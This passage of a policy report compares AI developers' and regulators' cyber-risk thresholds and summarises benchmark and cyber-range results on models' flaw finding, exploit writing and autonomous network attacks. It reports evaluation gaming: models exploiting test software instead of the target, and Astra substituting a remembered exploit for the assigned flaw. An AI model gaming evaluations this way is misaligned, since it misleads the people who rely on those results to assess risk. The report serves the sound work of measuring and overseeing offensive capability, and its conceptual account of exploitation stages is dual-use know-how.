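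The February 2025 version kept an autonomy level and replaced enablement with "uplift", meaning help that cuts the overall cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more. This definition fits the cost-based method that Rodriguez and colleagues at DeepMind were developing at the time. By January 2026 the autonomy level was gone. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the remaining level applies to a model that provides enough uplift with high-impact attacks "for additional expected harm at severe scale".

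With this wording, it doesn't matter which part of an attack the model helps with. Whether the bug-finding model or the network-roaming model meets the condition depends on how much extra harm DeepMind expects from it. An advantage of naming no skill is that the trigger can't become outdated when a particular skill stops mattering.

The January 2026 wording makes the result harder for outsiders to check. An outside tester could have built a small, badly secured network and seen whether a model took it over. The tenfold cost reduction was harder to test, but someone with a good cost table could have attempted it. Now uplift is enough if it leads to severe expected harm, so the result depends on the harm model. Murray and colleagues' estimates of added risk differed more than tenfold between human and simulated experts, which leaves a developer a lot of room to reach the answer it prefers.

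### Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

Meta defines its thresholds by outcomes rather than abilities, so it considers how far a model advances an attacker towards each outcome. The Frontier Model Forum quotes three for cyber risk. Cyber 1 is the automated end-to-end compromise of a corporate-scale network that follows best practice. Cyber 2 is the automated discovery and reliable exploitation of critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software. Cyber 3 concerns large-scale fraud and scams, which need neither exploits nor intrusions. Each outcome has its own threshold, so the first two together work much like a single threshold that either outcome can meet.

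Cyber 2 oddly requires the exploitation to happen "before defenders can find and patch" the flaws, so the result depends on who uses the model first. If software companies run it on their own code for three months before anyone else has access, many of the flaws will be fixed by the time attackers get it. If the weights leak on the first day, those flaws will still be there. The qualifier is sensible as a description of harm, but testing the model alone can't show whether it is met.

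Microsoft's framework has four levels, from Low to Critical, and defines the upper ones by how much the model helps the person using it. A model is High if it gives someone of low to medium skill meaningful uplift in carrying out highly disruptive or destructive attacks, for example through zero-day exploit chains or complex malware. It is Critical if it either helps a low-skilled person identify and exploit major vulnerabilities or enables a well-resourced expert to develop and execute "novel and effective strategies against hardened targets". Neither Critical criterion requires the model to work alone, which is the main difference from OpenAI's otherwise similar wording.

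Amazon's threshold is the purest example of a component trigger. It applies when a model gives material uplift, beyond what public tools offer, that would enable a moderately skilled person (in Amazon's description, someone with roughly an undergraduate's understanding of offensive hacking) to discover new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation. The bug-finding model would almost certainly meet this threshold, but the network-roaming model would not, regardless of how many companies' systems it encrypted.

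xAI, which is not among the six companies, took another approach in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025. Its main criterion for malicious use was that a deployed system should answer fewer than one in twenty restricted requests. This measures the safeguards, and it doesn't settle how capable a model has to be before xAI needs them.

### How much agreement is there?

The Frontier Model Forum sees a consensus in these texts around non-expert uplift and fully autonomous attacks, both of which concern whole attacks. The Forum also reports that nearly every company treats the discovery of zero-day exploits as a major marker, and calls it a "critical escalation point". So the companies roughly agree on the kind of event they fear, and most also use a single skill as a sign that it is getting close.

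The Forum's summary isn't consistent about the unit. It describes the consensus in one passage as concerning a model's ability to fully automate an end-to-end attack, and in the next as concerning systems that can automate or scale up "portions or the entirety" of one. The second version would cover far more models, because almost any useful hacking tool automates a portion of an attack.

The Forum recommends assessing five abilities to decide whether a model has crossed either threshold: planning an attack, discovering a zero-day exploit, developing complex malware, escalating privileges or moving through a system, and attacking a hardened target autonomously. Developers are supposed to compare the model with other available resources on each ability and consider how the abilities interact. This is a reasonable way to collect evidence, but the Forum acknowledges that nobody knows which combination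 of results is enough to cross a threshold. Two developers could therefore get identical results on all five and classify their models differently without either breaking its own rules.

The focus on unskilled attackers leaves a large gap. The Forum notes that frameworks generally don't consider how highly skilled, well-resourced groups might use a model, although these groups may be able to do the most harm. Microsoft's Critical level is a partial exception. The Forum suggests that such groups may get less immediate value from AI, which is plausible on average across all the stages of an attack. But a capable group that lacks only exploit writers would gain a great deal from a model with that one skill, and a threshold based on what novices can do may not capture that gain.

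The Forum also leaves open whether uplift should mean a large effect on one attacker or a small effect on very many. A model that made each of 50,000 fraudsters slightly better at fraud might upset the balance between attackers and defenders without enabling any sophisticated attack.

### What the law requires

SB 53 lets developers set the thresholds, but it defines catastrophic risk. The definition's cyber clause covers a model that carries out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision. The clause doesn't require the model to complete every stage of an attack, so an unsupervised break-in to a single important machine could fit. A model that wrote many zero-day exploits for a criminal gang would fall outside the clause, because the gang would be running the attack.

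This is a narrower idea of cyber risk than most companies use, but it only limits what the law counts as catastrophic, so a developer can still set a lower threshold. Anthropic's whole-operation trigger and OpenAI's either-or triggers both appear in documents written for this law.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI defines its "cyber offence" category much more broadly. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers that draws mainly on the Code, defines it as the risk of enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical systems. A model can contribute by significantly lowering the barriers to entry or significantly increasing the impact attackers achieve. OpenAI uses nearly the same definition in its compliance document and adds examples such as automated vulnerability discovery and exploit generation. A model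 that contributes only a single skill can therefore fall under the definition if the attacks it enables are large-scale and sophisticated.

OpenAI combines the two laws. Its cyber category follows the European definition, and its loss of control category includes autonomous conduct that would be a crime if a human did it, such as extortion or theft. Extorting money from the freight company could therefore come under either category, depending on whether a criminal or the model started the attack.

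The Code lets developers choose their tiers. According to METR, they need at least one tier for each risk that their current models haven't reached. OpenAI's highest cyber tier uses the same wording as the Critical level, which Astra has met, so if METR is right, OpenAI needs to write a higher tier.

Technical standards don't settle which unit to use either. OpenAI also draws on ISO 42001 and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, but these are general standards for managing AI and contain no hacking threshold. MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue comes closest, because it gives testers a shared vocabulary for component skills, but it has no equivalent for whole operations. Anthropic points out that the catalogue has no identification number for a model directing an entire attack or changing its plan partway through.

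### Which qualifiers can testers check?

Two triggers can use the same unit and still be met years apart because of adjectives such as "novel" and "hardened". Some of these adjectives can be tested fairly well, while others only seem testable.

"Functional" is probably the easiest term to check, because software can test whether an exploit works. In ExploitBench, which uses the 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine described earlier, programs award up to 16 markers of progress, from reaching the faulty code to running the attacker's own code. According to Anthropic, the programs replay the exploit with the browser's memory arranged in several different ways, so a model can't pass by hard-coding a memory address that happened to work once.

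Testers can also check whether a flaw is novel by reporting it to the software's maintainers and finding out whether they knew. Astra used two zero-days in V8 during a test, and OpenAI was disclosing them to the maintainers at the time of its September announcement. A novel strategy is much harder to recognise. Anthropic compared 13,873 observations of malicious activity with the ATT&CK catalogue, and every one fitted an existing category, so none of the activity, including the work of the most dangerous attackers, was novel in the sense of falling outside the catalogue. Counting new combinations of familiar techniques as novel would include almost every intrusion, since no two networks are the same.

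OpenAI partly explains what makes an operation novel by mentioning new zero-days and new methods of command and control (ways of sending instructions to captured machines). But if a new zero-day is what makes an operation novel, a model may have to meet much of the skill condition to meet the operation condition. The two conditions would then be less independent than the "or" between them suggests.

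None of OpenAI's texts attaches a number to "many", and the number of systems tested matters a great deal. Suppose the world has a thousand hardened critical systems and a model can break into 10% of them. Those hundred systems are surely "many", but if testers pick ten of the thousand at random, there is a 35% chance (0.9 to the power of ten) that the model fails on all ten. Ten failures in a row would rule out only success rates above roughly 26%, at the 95% confidence level. Ruling out lower rates requires testing more systems, which is expensive because experts must set up and judge each one.

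In practice, OpenAI relied on less. Its September announcement describes expert-led tests on one hardened browser and one hardened operating system, alongside benchmark results. Browsers and operating systems are very widely used, so someone who can break them can reach many machines. But the condition is about the number of systems, not the number of machines running them. The phrase "all severity levels" is less of a problem, because the most severe exploits are the ones that matter, and a model that can develop those can probably develop minor ones too.

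Testers can show how hardened a piece of software is by listing the protections that are switched on. The V8 builds in ExploitBench include a sandbox around part of the memory, randomised memory addresses and checks for overwritten data. Anthropic's Firefox test leaves out the browser's process sandbox, so success there means less. Both set-ups are easy to describe, and another laboratory could reproduce either one.

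An organisation is harder to specify. Meta's examples of good protection are full patching and multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Britain's AI Security Institute built a range called "Doing Life" with anti-virus software on every machine, old protocols disabled, and cryptographic signatures on network traffic to prevent tampering. The institute called these defences basic when it reported the results to Anthropic. Like the earlier range, this one has no active defenders. A real company with good security has people who notice an intruder and lock the account, and a test without them can't establish that a model would succeed against a hardened organisation. OpenAI's "reasonably hardened" at High and "hardened" at Critical presumably differ by something like this, but the framework lists no defences for either.

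In a test **without human intervention**, the tester can start the model and leave the room, but somebody still has to choose the target, provide the tools and decide when to stop. The institute's ranges give the model an objective and a starting point inside the network, which does much of the reconnaissance and initial access for it. In one version of ExploitBench, the surrounding software prompts the model to keep trying whenever it stops early. No human intervenes, but the model gets help that a person would otherwise have to give. An attacker could easily automate this prompting too, so it seems fair to count the result as autonomous.

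The texts also disagree about how much human involvement an autonomous attack can include. OpenAI's Critical condition allows none, but when OpenAI explained its decision about Astra, it described the ability as working "without a person guiding each step". If a person checked in twice a day and corrected the model's mistakes, the model would fit that description but not meet the Critical condition. Under SB 53's clause, only "meaningful" oversight excludes an attack, and someone who approves every command without reading it may not be providing meaningful oversight. These differences could decide how a model that needs occasional human help is classified.

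The phrase "high-level desired goal" in the operation condition has a similar problem. "Take over the account server at this address" and "make money from a freight company" are both goals, but the second leaves nearly all the planning to the model.

Whether a model gives "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift can be partly tested. A developer can compare a group of people using the model with a group using ordinary tools. The Frontier Model Forum describes trials of this kind, but they measure only the size of the effect. Someone still has to decide whether finishing 30% more tasks is "meaningful", and the Forum thinks the industry should agree on an answer.

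METR's template shows what a fully testable version might look like. One of its risk tiers covers a model that could autonomously execute damaging cyberattacks at no more than the cost of hiring human experts. The test is whether the model can solve, with 50% reliability, offensive challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. It defines reliability and difficulty with numbers and doesn't use the words "novel" or "hardened". METR offers the tier only as an illustration.

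This precision requires a change of unit. The tier describes attacks, but the test consists of challenges, and a model could solve many eight-hour exploit-writing challenges without being able to take over a company. Developers that keep the vaguer wording describe the condition they care about but have no test that decides whether a model meets it.

Because qualifiers such as "novel" and "hardened" are vague, how a developer handles uncertainty can matter more than its choice of unit. OpenAI reports that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. A developer that waits for proof that its model can carry out a "novel" attack on a "hardened" organisation might add safeguards much later than one that adds them unless it can rule this out.

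The table shows the unit each text uses and the two qualifiers that vary most. The wording for xAI is from August 2025, and the wording for the other companies, excluding OpenAI and Anthropic, is from January 2026.

| Text | Unit | Part played by people | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Skill or whole operation | Little, since the work is automated | Reasonably hardened, for operations |
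| OpenAI, Critical | Skill or whole operation | None, beyond setting a goal | Many hardened critical systems, or hardened targets |
| Anthropic, Tier 1 | Help with operations, using known techniques | Still needed for large operations | Not specified |
| Anthropic, Tier 2 | Whole operation, with new attack capabilities | None | Not specified |
| Google DeepMind | None; expected harm from uplift | Attacker with AI help | Not specified |
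| Meta | Whole operation, skill, or large-scale fraud | Little, for the operation and the skill | Well-protected company, or popular secure software |
| Microsoft, High | Destructive attack, with skills as examples | Attacker of low to medium skill | Includes critical infrastructure |
| Microsoft, Critical | Skill or novel strategy | Low-skilled attacker, or expert | Hardened, for the strategy |
| Amazon | Skill | Moderately skilled attacker | High-value vulnerabilities |
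| xAI | None; share of restricted requests answered | Not specified | Not specified |
| Frontier Model Forum | Whole attack, with skills as indicators | Non-expert, or nobody | Hardened in several frameworks |
| SB 53 | A cyberattack | No meaningful oversight | Not specified |
| EU Code of Practice | Any significant contribution to a large, sophisticated attack | Not specified | Includes critical systems |
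| METR's example tier | Whole attack, tested through separate challenges | None | Not specified |

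## How good are AI models at the separate skills?

Amazon's trigger and half of OpenAI's are about finding flaws in software and turning them into working exploits. AI models were fairly good at finding flaws before 2026, and they have since become much better at exploiting them. In May, no publicly available model could fully exploit more than one of the 41 browser flaws in a leading test, but in September OpenAI's Astra scored 100%.

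### From a crash to code execution

Most of the flaws in these tests are memory errors, which let a malformed input read or overwrite parts of a program's memory that it should never reach. Usually the program just crashes, and the attacker gains little more than a way to crash it again.

To get further, the attacker has to make the error controllable, so that it reliably reads or changes a chosen piece of memory without crashing the program. Security researchers call these reusable abilities primitives. As a defence, operating systems load programs at random addresses, so the attacker must first find out where everything is. V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, also keeps the objects that web pages create in an isolated region of memory called the heap sandbox. An attacker's early primitives work only inside the sandbox, and reaching the rest of the program's memory takes stronger ones. With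 those, the attacker can make the program run instructions of the attacker's choosing, which is called code execution and is usually the goal.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) grades models on how far they get along this path. For each of the 41 V8 flaws, the model receives the source code, a short description of the flaw, and the patch that fixed it. It then has 300 turns, each with some reasoning and one tool use. V8's normal defences stay on. The flaws are serious enough that Google offers $10,000 for the first working exploit of each. The table shows the number of flaws on which each model reached each stage in the best of three attempts.

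| Stage | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 41 | 40 | 40 |
| Triggers the flaw | 37 | 27 | 24 | 23 | 5 |
| Primitives inside the sandbox | 35 | 13 | 12 | 16 | 0 |
| Primitives outside the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Redirects the program | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Runs its own code | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

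Haiku 4.5 can trigger a few flaws but can't turn them into primitives, and three Chinese models had similar trouble. GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro build primitives inside the sandbox but almost never escape it. Because so many models get stuck there, *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026), a later paper using the same benchmark, reports sandbox escapes separately. Mythos Preview escaped on 21 flaws and went on to run its own code on 18 of them. Lack of time doesn't seem to explain the failures, since the number of turns models had left when they stopped varied widely.

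An attempt by Mythos Preview cost $204 on average. Three attempts at all 41 flaws would therefore cost about $25,000, or $1,400 for each flaw the model fully exploited. The cost per flaw is about a seventh of Google's reward, which is a very rough guide to what the same work costs when people do it.

Later models have done better. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 earned 78% of the available marks, against 69% for Mythos Preview and 40% for Opus 4.8. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a score of 100% for Astra. OpenAI gives full marks for a task only if the model runs its own code in at least one of five attempts, so Astra must have done this in all 41 tasks.

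### Finding flaws and exploiting them

The more exploitation a test requires, the further apart the models are. Anthropic's June results for Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 show this well.

Each of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks gives the model a description of a known flaw in open-source software, and the model only has to trigger that flaw. Opus 4.8 succeeded on 78.1% of the tasks and Mythos 5 on 83.8%.

Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test measures both finding flaws and exploiting them. The model receives one of about 830 entry points into fully patched open-source software, with no hint about where a flaw might be, and scores higher the further it exploits any flaw it finds. Opus 4.8 crashed 61.5% of the targets and Mythos 5 crashed 80.0%. Opus 4.8 reached a primitive for writing to memory on 18.2%, and Mythos 5 on 32.4%. Mythos 5 took control of the program's execution on 13 targets, and Opus 4.8 on none.

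In the Firefox 147 test, the model starts with crashes that an earlier Claude model had found, so nearly all the work is exploitation. Opus 4.8 produced a working exploit in 8.8% of 250 trials, and Mythos 5 in 88.4%. Opus 4.8 often gained partial control of the processor but rarely completed the exploit. Choosing the most promising crash is part of the task, so one very exploitable flaw could account for many of the successes, and the 88.4% shouldn't be read as the share of Firefox flaws that Mythos 5 can exploit.

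*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller et al., 2026) tests exploitation on a wider range of software. The current version has 869 challenges, of which 502 are in ordinary programs, 181 in V8 and 186 in the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system. The model receives an input that triggers the flaw and has to break into a remote machine to read a secret. In the original version, which had 898 challenges and a two-hour limit, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157, GPT-5.5 on 120 and Opus 4.7 on 7. GPT-5.5 did better on the kernel, succeeding on 22 challenges to Mythos Preview's 12.

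OpenAI also uses two newer benchmarks. SEC-bench Pro tests whether a model can find flaws in large JavaScript engines, using 183 confirmed flaws in V8 and its Firefox equivalent. SRE-Bench tests reverse engineering, which is working out what a program does without its source code. It has 262 files compiled from 19 privately developed programs, and the model must meet six objectives on each. Attackers need this skill because most commercial software, probably including the freight company's file-transfer server, comes without source code.

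The table combines Anthropic's June figures with those in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September launch announcement. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 / Fable 5 | Opus 5 | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 78.1 | 83.1 | 83.8 | – | – | – | – |
| SEC-bench Pro | – | – | – | – | – | 79.1 | 85.4 |
| OSS-Fuzz, any crash | 61.5 | 76.7 | 80.0 | – | – | – | – |
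| OSS-Fuzz, write primitive or better | 18.2 | 31.1 | 32.4 | – | – | – | – |
| SRE-Bench, one attempt | – | – | – | 12.5 | – | 55.9 | 88.0 |
| Firefox 147 | 8.8 | 70.8 | 88.4 | – | – | – | – |
| ExploitBench | 40 | 69 | 78 | 70 | – | 78.5 | 100 |
| ExploitGym, current version | – | – | 28.4 | 22.0 | 30.4 | 30.3 | 42.4 |

Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 equals or beats the older Mythos 5 across the company's own tests. It also says Mythos 5.1 is well ahead of Opus 5 on ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox and ExploitGym.

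Small differences between companies in this table mean little. Anthropic's ExploitBench figures combine three attempts, while OpenAI's combine five and give full marks for code execution, so Mythos 5's 78% and Sol's 78.5% are not directly comparable. A model's score can also change a lot between set-ups. GPT-5.5 solved 13% of ExploitGym in the original study, but OpenAI later reported 25.95%, according to VPN Central's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5.5-Cyber to Help Defenders Find and Patch Vulnerabilities Faster*.

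### Did Mythos get better at finding flaws?

Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview was a leap in both skills. In June 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, checked this claim against the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*

The claim held up for exploitation. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index, on which Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal, partly because testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on older benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks in the index test exploit writing, but it also includes some simulated networks.

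The evidence on discovery was much less clear. Every benchmark for finding flaws in source code was already too easy, so Epoch AI looked at public records of serious vulnerabilities at 21 notable organisations. The number of vulnerabilities exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May, just after Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview. But Anthropic was also giving those partners up to $100 million in credits to look for flaws, and an earlier model might have found as many with the same budget.

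Two other pieces of evidence suggest a smaller gain, though neither is conclusive. The start-up AISLE claims that even small, freely downloadable models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, but recognising a flaw that someone else has already found is easier than searching for it. Mythos Preview also found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier AI tools had already found most of the flaws Mythos Preview could find. It could also mean that curl has few flaws left, in which case even a far better model would find little.

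Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was very good at discovery, but that earlier models were too. Mythos Preview's advantage was probably more that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious. Part of this advantage comes from exploitation, because a model that writes a working exploit has shown that the flaw is real. A trigger based on discovery alone would be hard to set, since there may have been no moment in 2026 when models went from poor to good at it.

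Some exploitation tests also provide evidence about how well models discover flaws. In the original ExploitGym study, GPT-5.5 obtained the secret in 210 challenges but used the assigned flaw in only 120. In the other 90 it used another route, most often a stronger flaw it found near the assigned one. In a few cases, models dismissed the assigned flaw as useless and searched for a new one. Wang and colleagues caution that models may have learned of some flaws in these old software versions before the test.

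Prior knowledge is less of a problem in OpenAI's Sandbox Bench, a set of 22 challenges in which all but one of the flaws are zero-days. Astra broke 10 of the targets and Sol broke one. This is strong evidence that Astra is better at the combined task of finding and exploiting unknown flaws, but the scores don't measure the two skills separately.

### What the scores hide

Benchmarks now saturate quickly, meaning that models solve nearly all of their tasks. Lee and Brumley published ExploitBench in May, and Astra had full marks by September, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested. Astra also solved 99.2% of SRE-Bench with four attempts. OpenAI has retired the two benchmarks it used to test for its High level because they were saturated. A saturated benchmark can still show that a model has passed a certain level, but not by how much.

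The highest achievable score on a benchmark can also be well below 100%. Epoch AI estimates that about 5% of CyberGym's descriptions are too vague to identify the right flaw, and suspects that models already score close to the maximum. ExploitGym's designers told Epoch AI that only 60–70% of their original flaws allow code execution at all. If the same is true of the current version, Astra's 42.4% is about two-thirds of the highest achievable score.

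Scores can be too high because of contamination, which means that a model's training data included the answers or something close to them. OpenAI gives an example from ExploitBench, in which Astra received the description and patch for one flaw, CVE-2023-6702, and failed to exploit it. Astra then recalled a different known flaw, CVE-2024-0517, and used that one to run its own code. ExploitBench's automatic checks verify what the model achieved, not which flaw it used. ExploitGym would have rejected this solution, because it uses a second AI system to check that the exploit relies on the assigned flaw.

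How much contamination matters depends on whether the trigger concerns N-days or zero-days. An exploit works against an unpatched machine whether the model invented it or remembered it, so a contaminated score may still be a fair guide to the risk from N-days. It is a poor guide to zero-days, because the training data can't contain an exploit for a flaw that nobody has discovered.

To reduce the problem, OpenAI built a new version of ExploitBench from 20 high-severity V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%, according to OpenAI's launch announcement, though noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reproduces the table with 11.5% for Sol. Memory probably doesn't explain all of Astra's fall from 100% to 39.0%. The newer flaws may be harder, and the new score probably uses a stricter measure than the old one. OpenAI describes the new results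 as rates of code execution, and 39.0% is probably an average over all attempts, because counting each of the 20 flaws as exploited if any attempt succeeded would give a multiple of 5%. Astra's lead over Sol is proportionally much larger on the new set than on the old one, so memory can't be the main reason that Astra is better.

Many of the targets also lack defences that a real attacker would face. ExploitGym's headline scores are for software with its standard defences turned off. When Wang and colleagues turned them on and retested each model on the challenges it had solved, Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45, GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21, and GPT-5.4's from 54 to 3. The other four models no longer solved any. ExploitBench keeps V8's defences, but both it and the Firefox test run the JavaScript engine outside the full browser. OpenAI's expert-led tests on a real browser and operating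 system are more realistic in this respect.

Mythos Preview's results on V8 show how much a benchmark's design affects the score. With the defences on, it exploited 18 of 41 flaws (44%) in ExploitBench but only 17 of 185 (9%) in ExploitGym. ExploitBench uses flaws that experts know or strongly suspect to be exploitable, provides the patch, and counts the best of three attempts. ExploitGym includes flaws that may not be exploitable, doesn't provide the patch, and allows one attempt. If a developer set its trigger at exploiting a quarter of known V8 flaws, Mythos Preview would meet it on ExploitBench but not on ExploitGym.

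### From good scores to whole attacks

A high score for exploit writing shows that a model could supply that skill to an attacker who lacks only that. It is weaker evidence that the model could carry out the rest of an attack, because the tests leave out much of what makes a real attack difficult. Testers choose the target and usually supply the source code and the flaw. In ExploitGym, the model can also reset the target and try again after a failed exploit. A failed exploit on the freight company's server might crash it and lead an engineer to investigate.

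Staying hidden seems to be a relative weakness of AI models, and none of the benchmarks in the table requires it. OpenAI reports that the security company Irregular tested Astra on 22 challenges that each isolate one skill. Astra's average success rate was 100% in vulnerability research and exploitation, 100% in simulated network attacks, and 52% in evasion.

Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reported that models' success rate on the company's hardest private challenges rose from near zero in mid-2025 to about 60% by late autumn. But the same models still struggled to keep track of a network, stick to a long plan, or recover when an approach failed.

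A model that writes better exploits isn't necessarily better at whole attacks, either. Mythos 5 beats Mythos Preview by almost 18 percentage points on the Firefox test. But in tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, which Anthropic published, both models completed the attack on a simulated corporate network in six of ten attempts. On a somewhat better-defended network, Mythos Preview completed slightly more steps on average. The institute tested early versions of Mythos 5, which may have been weaker than the final one. Attacks on its networks also rely on weaknesses such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, so a model that is very good at browser exploits has little opportunity to use that skill there.

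## Can AI models carry out an attack from start to finish?

The best AI models can now often complete an attack on a small, poorly protected network without human help, if somebody has already broken into it. When Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) added basic defences to a similar network, no model it had tested by July 2026 could complete the attack, although one came within a step. There is very little published evidence about networks where people watch for intruders and respond.

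### How a cyber range works

Most tests of separate skills involve one program or one machine. A cyber range simulates a whole network, with several virtual computers, user accounts, files, and security weaknesses that the designers planted. The model starts on one computer and has to work out how to reach a goal elsewhere in the network.

Carrying out a whole attack is harder than doing the same steps separately, because nobody tells the model which step comes next. A password in a forgotten file may be useless until the model finds the server it opens, perhaps a hundred commands later. Much of what the model finds is irrelevant, and an early mistake can ruin all the later steps.

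Long tasks are also hard to score, because a single pass or fail at the end doesn't show how far a failed attempt got. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk from February 2025, describes how testers began dividing long tasks into checkpoints and reading the logs to find where models get stuck, and then moved on to building cyber ranges.

AISI's best-known range is "The Last Ones", the 32-step corporate network described earlier. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the steps form nine milestones, and the goal is to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. The model has to map the network, exploit flaws, steal credentials, move between machines and reverse-engineer software. It repeatedly chooses a command, runs it and reads the result, using the hacking tools in the Kali Linux operating system. Each attempt can use up to 100 million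 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The surrounding software condenses earlier work so that the model doesn't run out of memory.

AISI's estimate that a human would need 20 hours works out at less than 40 minutes per step, so much of the difficulty seems to come from finding the steps and joining them up. Results on isolated tasks support this, since a moderate lead on those tasks went with a much more important difference on the whole attack. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.4 passed 52.4% of AISI's expert-level isolated tasks but never finished "The Last Ones" in ten attempts. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, which passed 71.4% and 68.6% of the same tasks, were the first two models to complete the range.

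### Which models have completed a range?

The table shows AISI's results on its two older ranges. "Cooling Tower" simulates an attack on an industrial control system, meaning the computers that run physical equipment.

| Model | Results published (2026) | "The Last Ones" | "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | April | 0 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.4 | April | 0 of 10 | – |
| Mythos Preview, first version | April | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
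| GPT-5.5 | Spring | 2 of 10, later given as 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos 5, early versions | June | 6 of 10 | Not completed |
| Opus 5, early version | July | 8 of 10 | Not completed |

In April, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It completed all 32 in three of its ten attempts, so the other seven must have averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average. GPT-5.5 also averaged around 22 steps, according to a chart in The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

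Ten attempts are too few to rank the leading models. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is 26% to 88% for a model that succeeded six times out of ten, and 44% to 97% for one that succeeded eight times. AISI sensibly describes Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview as similarly capable of this kind of attack. The newer Mythos Preview's improvement over Opus 4.6, from zero successes to six, is much harder to explain by chance, so it is probably real.

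A developer using a whole-operation trigger could miss the moment when a model becomes able to complete an attack if the developer tests an early version and releases a later one. Completions rose from 3 to 6 between the two versions of Mythos Preview, which could be luck, but the newer version also finished "Cooling Tower", which no model had done before. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* concludes that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change AISI's estimates.

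The "Cooling Tower" range has produced the most confusing results. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the office-computing part of the network, so its failure was almost no evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. Mythos 5 writes exploits better than Mythos Preview but reached only two of the industrial milestones. Opus 5 captured three of the range's five flags on its best attempts. In a statement published by Anthropic, AISI said it draws no strong conclusion about Mythos 5's ability in industrial environments, and it later took the same view of Opus 5.

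The third range, "Doing Life", is similar to "The Last Ones" but adds the basic defences described earlier. It has 23 steps. By June, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 had both reached step 21. In July, Anthropic published AISI's finding that Opus 5 had reached step 22, although it completed fewer steps on average than the two Mythos models.

Under a trigger that requires a model to complete an entire operation without human help, finishing 22 of 23 steps counts as a failure. But 22 steps might be nearly as useful as 23 to a criminal with some hacking knowledge, because one hint or one command at the right moment could be enough to finish the attack. How much the missing step matters depends on what it is, and you can't tell that from the count.

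The date of the "first" complete attack also depends on the range chosen. Before Mythos Preview existed, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stole all the personal records in a detailed simulation of the Equifax data breach in two of five attempts. Anthropic reports that the model used only standard tools, recognised a publicly known flaw at once and wrote the exploit without looking anything up. Like the real breach, the attack ended in mass data theft, but it presumably needed a shorter or more obvious route than "The Last Ones".

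Cheating can also inflate any of these scores. In July, AISI reported finding it in every one of its cyber evaluations. A model that reaches the goal by exploiting the test software instead of the simulated network is credited with a success without showing the skill. Testers can catch this by reading the record of what the model did, but this is slow when an attempt runs to tens of millions of tokens.

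Range results haven't kept up with new model releases. AISI's list of posts in late November included no range evaluation of OpenAI's Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 or Google's Gemini 4. In September, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 was approaching Tier 2, its level for complete, autonomous operations, because the model was finishing more tasks by itself. But the capability tests Anthropic published for Mythos 5.1 cover only finding flaws and writing exploits. For Astra, the best public evidence on multi-stage attacks comes from the security company Irregular.

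### What "end-to-end" leaves out

AISI's ranges leave out initial access and the reconnaissance that comes before it. The model starts inside the network, as if the gang attacking the freight company already had its first account there. AISI still calls the ranges end-to-end simulations, and describes "The Last Ones" as running from initial reconnaissance to full network takeover.

How much this omission matters depends on the attacker. A gang with a stolen password can already get in, but a model working alone has to gain initial access itself, which adds a step that can fail. If that step succeeds 60% of the time, as in the ransomware estimates that Anterola and colleagues used, a model that completes 60% of attacks when it starts inside the network would complete about 36% when it starts outside.

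The designers also guarantee that a route exists. AISI specifies that models can follow a "planted attack path" through a small network. In a real company, a model can't know whether the next server leads anywhere. A large network has many more dead ends, but also more forgotten machines and reused passwords. Those weaknesses might make real networks easier in this one respect, but a model would need good judgement about when to give up on a lead.

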